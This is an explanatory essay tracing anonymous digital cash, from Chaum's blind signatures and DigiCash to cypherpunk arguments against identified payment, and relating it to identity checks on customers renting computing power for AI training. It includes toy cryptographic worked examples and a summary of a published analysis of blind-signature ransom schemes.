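# From anonymous digital cash to identity checks on cloud computing customers

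## Anonymous payment, identity checks and rented computing

In the 1980s and 1990s cryptographers designed digital money that people could spend without their bank learning where it went. The cypherpunks were among its keenest supporters. Their movement formed around a mailing list in 1992 and promoted cryptography as a defence of privacy against states and companies. They opposed laws that make banks identify their customers. Since 2023 researchers in AI safety and AI governance have asked for bank-style identity checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train large AI models. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024, and in November 2026 its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a rule on AI chips that relies on similar checks.

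David Chaum reported in *Achieving Electronic Privacy*, a magazine article from August 1992, that his company DigiCash had equipped two office buildings in Amsterdam so that copiers, fax machines, cafeteria tills and coffee machines accepted digital banknotes. Each note was a number that carried the bank's digital signature. Chaum had invented the blind signature, which let the bank sign the number without seeing it. When the note came back for deposit, the bank could confirm that it was valid without learning whose account it had come from.

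A company might want to rent 2,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a data centre outside the United States at the end of 2026. Under the new rule, as summarised in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the supplier of the chips needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip power in US export controls, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. About 750 H100s reach that limit, according to a TechCrunch estimate that appears in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so 2,000 would provide roughly 32 million units. The supplier therefore has to find out whom the data centre serves and who owns those customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote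 Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a data centre's refusal to supply this information counts as a warning sign.

The coffee buyer's bank knew who she was. She had an account, which the bank debited when it signed the note, so it could see how much she withdrew and when. But it could not link the withdrawal to her coffee purchase.

### Cash, cards and the record between them

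Cash and card payments leave different records. When a customer withdraws a note and spends it at a shop, the shop may deposit it or give it to the next customer as change. The bank records the withdrawal and any deposit, but usually has nothing that links them. A card payment consists of changes to two accounts, so it can't happen unless someone records who paid whom, how much and when. In *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash*, hosted by the Nakamoto Institute, the programmer Hal Finney explains that cash is attractive because a purchase leaves no record tying the buyer to it, so nothing about it can end up in a database.

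In *How to Make a Mint* (1997), Law, Sabett and Solinas, three cryptographers at the US National Security Agency, listed what paper money offers. People can carry it, recognise it, pass it on without a bank and get change from it, and it leaves no record of who spent it or where. They thought cash was the only conventional form of payment that left no record of either. But they also thought anonymous electronic cash could make money laundering and counterfeiting far more dangerous than paper money does.

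Chaum, Fiat and Naor pointed out in *Untraceable Electronic Cash* that serial numbers make paper money traceable in principle. In practice, a bank would have to log the numbers at the counter, and a note may change hands several times before it returns. Digital notes are easier to trace. In a simple design without blinding, the bank signs a number at withdrawal and receives the same number at deposit, so a computer can easily match the two. Chaum expected the resulting dossier to be far more intrusive than those companies were compiling in 1992. Its entries would also carry digital signatures, so anyone who obtained a copy could verify it.

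Chaum granted that such records have legitimate uses. A bank has good reason to know that a loan applicant defaulted on four similar loans in the past two years, and other borrowers bear the cost if it doesn't. He objected that organisations all file people under the same key (in the United States, the social security number), which lets anyone with access join records from unrelated parts of a person's life.

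### Anonymity, pseudonymity and untraceability

Everyday speech runs these words together. A payment system can offer one of them and lack another, so they need separate definitions.

In *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) define a person as anonymous to an observer who cannot sufficiently identify them within a set of people, called the anonymity set. Anonymity therefore depends on who is observing and how many others are in the set. Suppose 10,000 customers have each withdrawn one identical one-dollar coin, and the bank has no other information. When a coin comes back, each customer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one who spent it. If only one customer has withdrawn a coin, no cryptography can make her anonymous, which is why Law and colleagues remark that the pool of coins must be large. Pfitzmann and Hansen observe that even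 a million extra people in the set do very little to protect a customer if other evidence already points to her. If the observer forgets nothing, the set can shrink over time but cannot grow.

Pseudonymity is the use of an identifier other than a real name, such as a pen name, an account number or a cryptographic key. How much it hides depends on who can look up the holder. In one of Pfitzmann and Hansen's examples, a bank can look up who holds an account, but the public ordinarily cannot. A phone number in a public directory hides nothing, while some pseudonyms can be linked to their holder only by the holder. Someone who keeps the same pseudonym for years can build a reputation and be held to account under it. But everything they do under it forms a single history, and one disclosure can attach their name to all of it.

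A payment is untraceable if the bank cannot link the coin it issued to the coin that somebody later deposits. Pfitzmann and Hansen's nearest term is unlinkability, which covers any two things an observer might try to connect. Digital money with untraceable payments is called ecash. Untraceability and anonymity can fail separately. A customer who orders a book with an untraceable coin and types in her home address has told the shop who she is, though the bank learns nothing about the book. Someone who pays in person with a plain numbered coin may be a stranger to the shopkeeper, but the bank can identify her from the number. Law and colleagues therefore require electronic cash to provide both payer anonymity during the payment and untraceability afterwards.

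### The steps of an identity check

"Know your customer", or KYC, requires a business to establish who its customer is, and often what the customer intends, before or while serving them. A check has four steps. The firm collects the customer's name, address and identity document and, for a company, details of the people behind it. It verifies these details against evidence other than the customer's word. It keeps the records so that investigators can consult them later. Finally, it reports to the authorities whatever the law requires.

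The main difficulty is verification. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulation, warns that customers can fake much of the information that providers hold about them, from billing addresses to device identifiers. A well-funded buyer can also act through other companies. Banks check risky clients more thoroughly through "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the beneficial owner, the person who controls or substantially owns the company that holds the account. Heim and colleagues think something similar could work for AI computing because so few customers rent at the scale in question, but that reason would not apply to checks on every small customer.

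The last two steps, keeping a copy and reporting, matter most for the customer. A firm that looks at a passport and hands it back sees the details once, but if it keeps a copy, a thief may steal that copy or a court may demand it. Reporting sends the information to people the customer never dealt with.

The case for giving this work to private firms is that they already deal with the customer, hold many of the records for their own reasons, and can refuse service. Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which must check passengers' identities, keep records and in some cases deny boarding, and to telephone and internet companies, which in some countries must retain data on what their customers do. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules put the same sort of duty on banks. BIS took this approach in a chip rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026. For certain exports to China, the rule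 requires the final recipient to run "rigorous" KYC procedures that keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

A further reason in AI is that governments depend heavily on what developers report about their own work, and Heim and colleagues argue that developers have growing incentives to obscure that work. A cloud provider's records offer a second account of it. The argument is weakest where the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, as they often are at the frontier of AI. A duty that begins when a customer signs up would miss a company that trains models on its own machines, so Heim and colleagues want internal use to count. They also concede that developers could move to countries with laxer rules unless governments coordinate.

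### What a cloud provider rents out, and what it can see

A cloud provider sells time on its computers. Under "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), the customer gets processing, storage or networking and runs software of their choice on it, whereas someone who pays to use a finished AI model gets only the model. AI developers mainly rent time on accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Providers link thousands of these chips into clusters, which developers rent because they are so expensive to build. The 2026 rule uses the term "remote access" without defining it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets it as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity there. In the mid-2020s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026),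 Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries.

Heim and colleagues worked out what providers know about such customers from published privacy policies and from interviews that ended in February 2024.

| Kind of information | Examples | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes, though customers can fake much of it |
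| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it |
| Cluster | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance |
| Single machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers collect it |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No, by design |

The table has no row for the customer's purpose because no meter records it. A provider can ask the customer, or try to infer the purpose from the other rows.

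A provider can use the bill to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, about 7.8 million seconds, and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The customer cannot have used more than 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million, or 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips rarely run at full speed, and at 40 percent of their peak the total would be about 3.1 × 10²⁵. The maximum limits the size of any model the customer could have trained, but it does not establish that they trained one that large. Training several smaller models or running a long scientific simulation would produce the same bill.

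Technical readings can help a provider narrow down what a customer is running. Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. They cite classifiers, trained on an MIT collection of more than 3,000 accelerator jobs, that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers behind such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and real customers' jobs would probably be messier and harder to classify. Even at 95 percent accuracy, a provider would misjudge 50 jobs in every 1,000, and a misjudgement could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers could also disguise their work, though this would probably slow it down.

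None of this reveals whether the training data are novels or protein sequences. To find out, the provider would have to look at the customer's code and data, unless special hardware let the customer prove a single fact about the work while keeping the rest hidden. Heim and colleagues thought such hardware needed further development. Ordinarily, the provider is rather like a card company, which sees the payer, the shop and the amount but not what was bought.

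### Three senses of lineage

Identity checks on cloud customers could be linked to the fight over anonymous money in several ways. Some of the same people may be involved, such as someone who posted to the cypherpunks' list or worked on ecash and later took part in the debate over AI computing. The same arguments may recur, for instance that a record made for one purpose will eventually serve another, or that criminals will evade a check while everyone else puts up with it. Officials may also take definitions and procedures from banking law when they write rules for data centres.

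Any one of these can be true without the others. People in similar situations often arrive at the same argument without having read each other's work. An official can copy a procedure from a banking rule without having heard of Chaum. The US plan to identify foreign cloud customers includes a "customer identification program", a term from US banking law, which Heim and colleagues describe as essentially a KYC programme. If the procedure was inherited, it came from bank regulators, whose rules the cypherpunks opposed.

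Each case, from ecash to the 2026 rule, therefore raises separate questions about who was involved, what they argued and what the legal text borrowed. Each question needs different evidence. A name that appears in both debates would be evidence of who was involved, but not of what the law borrowed. Nor would matching phrases in two regulations show that anyone had carried an argument from one to the other.

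## David Chaum's ecash and the company DigiCash

In *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983), Chaum wrote that the design of electronic payment systems could affect both personal privacy and the criminal use of payments, and that a new system should ideally address both. He described the privacy problem at greater length in *Security Without Identification* (1985). Shops and banks were replacing paper records with electronic ones, and tills were starting to capture data at the point of sale. Pay television, electricity meters and sensors buried in toll roads were beginning to send data directly to billing computers. Chaum feared a "dossier society", in which computers could infer people's habits, movements and acquaintances from their purchases. He expected harm even if nobody misused the files, because people who didn't know who might see their records would change their behaviour.

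He took the companies' losses seriously too. Bad cheques and misused cards were costing billions of dollars a year, and the obvious remedy was to collect more data and link it more closely, perhaps with national identity cards or fingerprints. Chaum thought companies could have the protection without the data, and for payments he proposed the blind signature. (His plan also had people prove facts about themselves under a different pseudonym with each organisation.)

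### Blind, sign, unblind, spend, deposit

Chaum explained the blind signature with an envelope lined with carbon paper. The customer writes a random number on a slip, seals it inside and takes the envelope to the bank. The bank deducts a dollar from her account and stamps the outside with a mark that means "worth one dollar". The carbon paper copies the mark onto the slip. She opens the envelope at home and spends the slip. When a shop deposits it, the bank recognises its own mark but can't tell which envelope the slip was in.

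In the digital version, numbers replace the envelope and the stamp. The bank signs with RSA, a method that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had proposed. It picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n together with an exponent e. It keeps a second exponent, d, secret, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To sign a number m, the bank raises it to the power d and takes the remainder after division by n, written mᵈ mod n. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and taking the remainder after division by n, which gives m again.

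Suppose the primes are 3 and 11. Then n is 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 20. The exponents e = 3 and d = 7 work, because 3 × 7 is 21. The customer wants a coin with the number 5, and she picks 2 as her random blinding factor r.

| Step | What happens | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | The customer disguises the coin number and sends the result, B, to the bank | B = m × rᵉ mod n | 5 × 2³ = 40, so B = 7 |
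| Sign | The bank debits her account, signs B and returns S | S = Bᵈ mod n | 7⁷ = 823,543, so S = 28 |
| Unblind | She divides out the blinding factor, which leaves the bank's signature C on her coin | C = S ÷ r mod n | 28 ÷ 2 = 14 |
| Spend | She gives the shop the coin number and signature, and the shop checks them | Cᵉ mod n = m | 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5 |
| Deposit | The bank repeats the check, looks for the number on its list of spent coins and credits the shop | Cᵉ mod n = m | 14³ leaves 5, and 5 is not on the list |

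Unblinding works because raising rᵉ to the power d gives r. The bank's signature on m × rᵉ is therefore r times its signature on m, so dividing by r leaves the signature on m.

The bank received the blinded number 7 and returned the signature 28. Later it sees a coin numbered 5 with the signature 14. Suppose another customer sent it the blinded number 13 on the same day. If the coin came from the first customer, her blinding factor was 2. If it came from the second, his was 17, because 17³ mod 33 is 29 and 5 × 29 mod 33 is 13. Exactly one blinding factor connects each blinded number the bank could have received to the coin. The customers chose their factors at random, so each match is equally likely.

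More computing power would not help the bank trace payments, because it can already list every possibility for n = 33 and learns nothing from the list. Chaum therefore called the payments "unconditionally" untraceable. The bank's protection against forgery is weaker in principle, because it depends on nobody being able to find p and q from n. Someone with a much better computer could forge coins, but still couldn't use the numbers to link old payments to the people who made them.

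If a customer withdrew an unusual sum and a shop deposited the same sum a second later, the two changes in balance would reveal that she had paid the shop. To prevent this, Chaum proposed that people withdraw notes in standard denominations and hold them for a while before spending them.

The example also leaves out a protection against forgery. Anyone could pick the number 4, cube it to get 64, and present the remainder, 31, as a coin with the signature 4. The coin would pass the check even though the bank hadn't signed it. Chaum and colleagues therefore had the bank sign f(x), where x is the coin number and f is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A forger can still make up a signature and calculate what f(x) would have to be, but can't find an x that produces that value.

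Because the bank can't read what it signs, it can't rely on a value written on the coin. *Basic Security of the ecash Payment System* (Schoenmakers, 1997), written by a DigiCash cryptographer, describes the working system and explains that each denomination had its own exponent. In its example, 3 stood for half a cent, 5 for one cent and so on up to 41 for $10.24. By choosing the exponent, the bank fixed the coin's value and knew how much to debit. The real n was at least 768 bits long, or about 230 decimal digits, and Schoenmakers considered forgery at that size entirely infeasible while an issue of coins remained valid.

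### Spending the same coin twice

A customer who has paid with the coin (5, 14) still has both numbers on her computer and can send them to another shop, which is called double spending. The simplest defence is the list of spent coins in the last row of the table. The bank uses it to pay only the first shop that presents a coin, so a shop has to contact the bank before it hands over the goods.

In DigiCash's internet system, as Schoenmakers describes it, the customer's software encrypted the coins so that only the bank could read them, which stopped the shop from stealing them on the way. The bank needed to store only the coin numbers, at 20 bytes each. Ten bytes would have been enough, and at that length a one-gigabyte disk could hold about 100 million numbers. Chaum had already pointed out that a bank could discard old numbers if coins carried expiry dates. Storing the list was cheap, but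 Chaum thought in 1992 that checking with the bank each time was far too expensive for a purchase as small as a newspaper.

The offline scheme that Chaum and colleagues presented in 1988 lets the shop accept a coin without calling the bank. The coin contains the customer's account number in a form that nobody can read unless she spends the coin twice. Suppose the account number in binary is 1011. Her computer picks a random string, say 0110, and compares it with the account number digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, which gives 1101. Either string alone looks random, but comparing 0110 with 1101 in the same way gives back 1011.

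Each coin contains many such pairs, all made with fresh random strings. When the customer pays, the shop sends her a random series of ones and zeros, with one digit for each pair. She reveals the first string of the pair if the digit is a one and the second if it is a zero. The shop later passes her answers to the bank, which learns nothing from them because it has only one string from each pair. If she spends the coin again, the second shop will almost certainly send a different series. Wherever the two series differ, the bank gets both strings and can compute her account number. With 20 pairs, two random series would match completely only about once in a million times.

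Because the bank can't see what it is signing, it needs some assurance that the customer put her real account number in the coin. She submits twice as many blinded candidates as the coin needs, say 40. The bank picks 20 at random and has her reveal their contents. If they are in order, it signs the other 20 together as one coin. To get a coin with no trace of her account number, she would have to guess which 20 the bank would choose, out of about 138 billion possible combinations.

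Chaum and colleagues found two ways to abuse this. A customer could describe her payment at one shop to a dishonest second shopkeeper, who would send the bank an identical report. The bank would know that one shop was lying, but it couldn't tell which one or identify the customer. Chaum and colleagues proposed giving each shop its own fixed series of ones and zeros, so that no two shops could submit the same report. The bank, which knows every customer's account number, could also invent a second payment to frame an innocent customer. To prevent this, the customer adds random values to each candidate and signs a commitment to them at withdrawal. The bank sees half of these values when it opens candidates and learns another only if she spends twice, so a value from the unopened half is proof that she did. Her protection from a false accusation then depends on the strength of her digital signature,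 although her privacy remains unconditional.

The scheme catches double spenders only after they have cheated, so someone could spend one coin in a hundred shops in an afternoon and disappear before the shops reported to the bank. Chaum proposed to prevent this with a tamper-resistant chip in the customer's device that would approve each coin only once. DigiCash's banks kept the online check, and in 1997 Schoenmakers still listed offline ecash among future extensions.

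### A hidden payer and a visible payee

Ecash gave anonymity to the payer but not to the shop. The shop had to deposit its coins in its own account, so the bank could see how much it took in, though not from whom. The cypherpunks wanted anonymity for both sides. Chaum thought it was useful that shops were not anonymous, because this made ecash less attractive for some of the crimes that paper money makes easy.

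Chaum let payers trace their own payments mainly to counter extortion and bribery. The payer chooses the coin's number, so she can keep a record of it. If someone extorts a coin from her, she can give its number to the bank. The bank can then name the account that received the coin or, if nobody has deposited it yet, refuse it when someone tries to. The same procedure makes stolen coins worthless. The shop and the bank can't trace a coin back to the payer unless she agrees.

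This works best when the payer wants the recipient caught, as victims of extortion usually do. Someone who pays a bribe has also committed a crime and would expose herself by coming forward, so the deterrent is the recipient's fear that she might report him later. Tracing by the payer is even less effective against black-market sales, where both sides are satisfied, although the seller's growing bank balance remains visible.

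Chaum also described a variation that hides the payee, intended for wages, refunds and similar payments from organisations to individuals. For example, an employee makes up a coin number, blinds it and gives the blinded number to her employer. The employer has the bank sign it and pays for the coin from its own account. The employee then removes the blinding, and neither the employer nor the bank can find out where she deposits the coin. A payer can trace a coin only if it knows the coin's number, which the employer never learns.

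### The perfect crime

Von Solms and Naccache (1992), in *On Blind Signatures and Perfect Crimes*, showed what a kidnapper could do with blind signatures. They started from a Japanese case of the early 1970s, taken from a book of Interpol stories. A man calling himself Kobayashi opened an account at a Tokyo bank, deposited 15,000 yen and received a card. About a month later he kidnapped an actor's baby and demanded 5 million yen, payable into that account. The police had the bank's central computer track cash machine withdrawals as they happened, posted officers near the machines, and caught him a few days later when he tried to take out money.

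If the bank had used blind signatures, Kobayashi could have chosen the coin numbers and blinding factors himself. He would have posted the blinded numbers to the authorities and told them to have the bank sign the numbers and publish the results in a newspaper. With the toy key above, he would post 7 and the newspaper would print 28. Only Kobayashi would know to divide it by 2. When a shop later deposited the coin numbered 5, the bank would have no reason to notice it.

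Chaum's safeguard fails here because the victim's family never learn the coin numbers. No one has to meet the kidnapper, either. An ordinary cash ransom is also hard to trace, but someone has to collect it, and the police can watch the pickup point.

DigiCash's system had a feature that might have helped against a kidnapper who demanded a ransom in ecash. Customers could return unspent coins to the bank, but Schoenmakers notes that nobody could return more than they had withdrawn. After a kidnapping, a bank could in principle cancel the whole current issue of coins and replace only those that customers returned under this rule. The kidnapper could not exchange the ransom because he would have no withdrawals to count against it. But the bank would have to act before he spent it, and every honest customer would have to exchange their coins.

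Von Solms and Naccache reworked a single case and did not estimate how often such crimes might happen. They thought blind signatures had great benefits and did not want to abandon them. They recommended only that researchers find more formal ways to analyse new security designs for conflicts of this kind.

### Anonymity that a judge can lift

One reply was that payment systems like this would handle only small sums. Stadler, Piveteau and Camenisch (1995) objected in *Fair Blind Signatures* that software could move a large sum by making thousands of small payments automatically. They proposed blind signatures that a trusted third party, such as a judge, can trace when the law requires it. Piveteau worked for the Union Bank of Switzerland, which also supported his two co-authors.

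In the simplest version, the customer creates two labels that only the judge can decrypt. The first contains the coin's number, and she gives it to the bank when she withdraws the coin. The second contains the withdrawal's reference number, and she puts it in the coin itself. As in the offline scheme, the bank opens half of a batch of candidates to check that she filled in the labels honestly. If the police are investigating a suspicious withdrawal, such as one made to pay a ransom, the judge decrypts the first label and tells the bank which coin to look for. If they have a suspicious coin, for example in a money-laundering case, the judge decrypts the second label and the bank can see who withdrew the coin.

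Stadler and colleagues admitted that this doesn't solve blackmail in general. It works if the blackmailer forces a customer to withdraw coins in the normal way. But he could instead force the bank to sign with the old, truly blind method, which would leave no labels to decrypt. In the version von Solms and Naccache imagined, Kobayashi dictates his instructions to the authorities, so he could demand the old method.

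In *Revokable and Versatile Electronic Money*, Jakobsson and Yung addressed this harder case, in which a criminal forces the bank to issue coins blind, and called it a "bank robbery". They argued that nobody can trace such coins as long as the bank's signature alone makes a coin valid. In their design, checking a coin could sometimes also require the help of an independent ombudsman, so a signature extorted from the bank would no longer guarantee that the coin was good.

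All of these designs require customers to trust someone new. Customers are anonymous to the bank but not to the judge, and mathematics does not protect them if the judge is corrupt or a later law allows tracing for minor offences. The 1988 offline scheme also identifies offenders, but only those who spend a coin twice, and it does so without anyone deciding that a customer deserves it. No similar mechanism could detect a ransom, because a ransom coin is mathematically the same as any other, so someone has to judge the circumstances.

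### DigiCash and its banks

Chaum founded DigiCash to turn these designs into products. Bitcoin Magazine's *The Genesis Files*, a history of the company, dates its founding to 1990, while Kalat writes in *Nervous System* that it was running by 1989. The company was based in Amsterdam and at first worked on smart cards and an unsuccessful government road toll project. In May 1994, DigiCash's press release *World's first electronic cash payment over computer networks* announced the demonstration of a payment from a personal computer to another workstation. Chaum said people could use the system to pay for a newsletter by email, repay a friend five dollars or order a pizza.

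The company then ran a public trial with its own currency, CyberBucks. *eCash*, a timeline on Chaum's website, dates the start of the trial to 1994. The Globe reported in 1995 that DigiCash planned to give $100 in CyberBucks to each of the first 10,000 internet users who downloaded its software.

DigiCash needed banks to offer ecash in national currencies, and it sold them licences. Mark Twain Bank in St Louis became the first licensee in late 1995. In March 1996, *Europeans Can Now Make Cash Purchases on the Information Superhighway* (EUnet and DigiCash, 1996) announced a launch in Finland, where the internet provider EUnet worked with Merita Bank. In May, DigiCash (1996) announced a pilot with Deutsche Bank, one of the largest banks in the world. By October, when *Advance Bank First to Provide DigiCash's Ecash System in Australia* (Advance Bank and DigiCash, 1996) appeared, the Swedish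 post office, Posten, was also a licensee. Advance Bank and DigiCash promoted ecash as a secure way to pay without sending card details over a network, and pointed out that card transactions were relatively expensive. According to Bitcoin Magazine, Credit Suisse, Bank Austria and Norway's Norske Bank joined later.

Like the coffee buyer's bank, these banks knew who their customers were. *Detecting Double Spending*, Finney's plain-language guide to the 1988 scheme, describes a customer who shows identification when she opens her account and proves her identity again at each withdrawal. Schoenmakers describes how this worked online. The customer's software created a key, she registered it with the bank using a PIN, and the bank refused any withdrawal request that she hadn't signed with it.

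DigiCash had more success attracting banks than users. According to Bitcoin Magazine, Mark Twain Bank had signed up 5,000 users and 300 merchants by 1998. In 1996, employees frustrated by failed deals had pushed for a change of policy. Michael Nash, who had worked at Visa, became chief executive, the company moved its headquarters to Silicon Valley, and Chaum stayed as chief technology officer. DigiCash went bankrupt in 1998. In August 1999, the Seattle company eCash Technologies announced in *eCash Acquires Technologies from DigiCash* that it had bought the technology, including the patented blind signature.

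### Why DigiCash failed

Chaum told Forbes in 1999, in an interview that Bitcoin Magazine quotes, that ecash struggled because neither merchants nor customers would adopt it without the other. He added that as the web grew, its users became less sophisticated on average, and it was hard to explain to them why privacy mattered.

Kalat thinks the company was too early. Almost nobody used the internet when DigiCash started, so there was little online commerce to protect. That fits the company's first years, but it doesn't fit well with Chaum's account, in which the growth of the web made things harder. If Kalat were right, ecash should have done better each year as more people went online. The figures from Mark Twain Bank suggest it didn't, although they cover only one bank and include no earlier numbers for comparison.

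A third explanation is the company's dealings with other businesses. Bitcoin Magazine repeats stories that Microsoft offered about $100 million to include ecash in Windows 95 and that Chaum asked for two dollars per copy instead. Visa reportedly offered to invest $40 million, and two large Dutch banks reportedly proposed deals worth tens of millions. Bitcoin Magazine presents all this as hearsay and relies partly on a 1990s article in a Dutch magazine whose writer it could not name. If the stories are true, the lack of merchants and users was partly the company's fault, because Windows would have put the software on millions of computers. But the banks that signed up made little effort to promote ecash, so wide distribution might not have been enough.

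Bitcoin Magazine and Kalat do not mention any regulator stopping ecash or any law banning it. Their accounts suggest that DigiCash failed as a business, so its bankruptcy is little evidence of whether governments would have tolerated untraceable payments on a large scale. Several people who had worked with the company carried on without it. Bitcoin Magazine names Nick Szabo and Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn as DigiCash contributors who were also cypherpunks.

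### Chaumian ecash in the 2020s

In ecash the bank kept the accounts and approved every payment. Bitcoin Magazine points out that the bank could therefore have closed the account of an organisation such as WikiLeaks, however private the payments to it were. Some projects still used blind signatures for money in 2025. GNU Taler, a free software payment system, kept Chaum's arrangement, in which buyers are anonymous but merchants' income is visible and therefore taxable. Cashu and Fedimint issue blindly signed tokens in exchange for bitcoin. A single operator holds the bitcoin in Cashu and a group holds it jointly in Fedimint, so users must trust the holders not to steal it. But a Cashu user doesn't need an account with the operator, whereas DigiCash's banks knew the name of everyone who withdrew a coin.

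## The cypherpunk case against identified payment

Chaum designed ecash for banks that knew their customers. Leading cypherpunks went further and wanted people to be able to deal with each other online without anyone having to identify them. Timothy May wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in 1988, distributed it at a cryptography conference that year and read it at the cypherpunks' founding meeting in September 1992. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), Eric Hughes explained why the group was building anonymous payment systems. Finney's essay on electronic cash appeared around the same time in *Extropy*, a magazine for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing.

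These texts claim that a free society depends on privacy, that organisations will abuse records once they have them, and that strong cryptography will make identity rules impossible to enforce. Someone could accept the first two claims and still think May was wrong about enforcement. The three men did not represent everyone on the list. May (1993) told newcomers that many members cared only about privacy and that others wanted to take power away from multinational corporations.

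### Privacy and the open society

Hughes defines privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". He distinguishes it from secrecy, which means keeping something from everyone. Both parties to a purchase remember it and may talk about it. A law against talking would restrict speech, which he considers even more fundamental to an open society than privacy. He therefore argues that each party should learn only what the transaction requires. A shop assistant who sells a magazine for cash doesn't need the buyer's name. An email provider needs to know only where to deliver a message and how much the customer owes. If the payment system always identifies the payer, she can no longer choose whether to reveal herself. Hughes concludes that an open society needs anonymous payment, along with digital signatures for people who want to prove who they are.

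This is a good argument for people who already want privacy, but Hughes asserts in his first sentence that an open society needs it, without saying why. Chaum had given a reason, which was that people behave differently when they don't know who might see their records, and May gave examples. In *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities* (1994), he passed on a report that opposition forces in Burma were using PGP, a free encryption program, on laptops in the jungle. In *Untraceable Digital Cash, Information Markets, and BlackNet* (1997), he added a long list of people whom governments had treated as enemies, including Galileo, Solzhenitsyn, Nelson Mandela and the gangster John Gotti. These examples make a strong case for private communication under governments that jail dissidents, but they are weaker support for anonymous payment in a country where police need a court order to see bank records.

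Hughes doesn't explain who decides what a transaction requires. A detective who isn't a party to the sale might need the buyer's name even if the shop doesn't. May granted that American buyers of guns, explosives and certain chemicals already had to identify themselves. He thought such exceptions were few, and pointed out that people had bought things with cash even in totalitarian states. But he was comparing digital cash with ordinary purchases, whereas identity rules for banks apply to accounts. An ecash bank could obey such a rule, as DigiCash's banks did, without reducing the privacy of Hughes's magazine buyer.

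### Why Finney distrusted privacy laws

Finney started from records that already existed. Telephone companies used their call logs for marketing, banks photocopied cheques, and new "matching" techniques combined such sources. One proposed remedy was a law against using information for any purpose other than the one it was collected for. Under such a law, a bank could not work out a customer's income from her account and pass the figure to a mailing list company.

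Finney raised three objections to such a law. It would be almost impossible to enforce, because information is so easy to collect and use. Governments also tend to exempt themselves, and he doubted that the US tax authorities would stop matching records to find tax evaders. Finally, the law would restrict what private people may do with information, which he expected his readers to find unacceptable. Hughes was equally sceptical of relying on goodwill, because governments and companies benefit from sharing what they know about people.

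Only the first objection should worry a reader who doesn't share Finney's politics. His examples show that organisations reuse records, not that they abuse them, and many people would approve of catching tax evaders. He also didn't consider laws that limit what companies collect. Still, he identified a real weakness in rules about use. Outsiders can rarely tell what a company does with the data it holds, so not creating a record is a surer way to prevent its misuse.

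May looked forward to "data havens", which would have made matters worse for the people described in the records. These would be databases in places with permissive laws, and customers would use them anonymously and pay with digital cash. The havens could sell medical data, lists of tenants who hadn't paid their rent, and credit histories older than US law allowed. May regarded the limit on old credit records as an infringement of his own rights. Untraceable payment would protect the buyer of such a file, but not the tenant or patient described in it. Hughes's advice to reveal as little as possible doesn't help a patient much either, since her doctor has to know what is wrong with her.

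### Could a government enforce identity rules?

May predicted in 1988 that within ten years, faster computers and networks would make anonymous dealing "economically feasible and essentially unstoppable". Ecash alone could not make dealings anonymous, because an ordinary email carries the addresses of its sender and recipient. Finney called digital cash pointless without a way to hide those addresses. The cypherpunks hid them with remailers, a simpler version of the mix, which Chaum had also invented.

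The sender encrypts her message and its destination with the remailer's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt but not to decrypt. The remailer decrypts them with its secret key, removes her details and sends the message on. She can route it through several remailers in turn, and as long as one is honest, no single operator can connect her with the recipient. To receive a reply, she encrypts her own address with a remailer's key and attaches the result. The recipient sends this to the remailer with his answer, without learning who she is. May counted about 20 cypherpunk remailers at the end of 1994.

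May also wanted to hide the identity of the person being paid. In 1997 he described work by Ian Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, and similar work by Doug Barnes, Finney and others. It would let anyone issue or exchange coins, so coins could pass from person to person, as banknotes do, without banks or regulators seeing the exchanges. May thought a dishonest issuer would soon lose its customers, because testers could buy coins anonymously, try to redeem them and publish the results.

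In arguing that governments couldn't prevent this, he treated the internet as a set of computers joined by links. If officials can read every link but not people's own computers, users can encrypt messages before sending them. If people can also reach computers abroad, they can move a forbidden service to a country that permits it, which Hughes called "regulatory arbitrage". A government would therefore have to inspect nearly every computer and connection, including connections that cross its borders. May thought that only a police state would try this, and that no country could afford to disconnect from the internet instead. By 1997 he saw no stable middle ground between a "total state" and "crypto anarchy", his name for a society in which cryptography puts people's dealings beyond government control.

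May had tested part of the idea in 1993 with BlackNet, an experimental market for secrets. Buyers and sellers sent encrypted messages through chains of remailers to a public internet forum, so nobody could tell who had posted a message or which reader it was for. According to May, nobody used BlackNet for espionage, though someone offered him information about the CIA and African diplomats, and the Oak Ridge laboratory told its employees to report any contact with it. The experiment showed that strangers could negotiate anonymously, but it gave them no untraceable way to pay.

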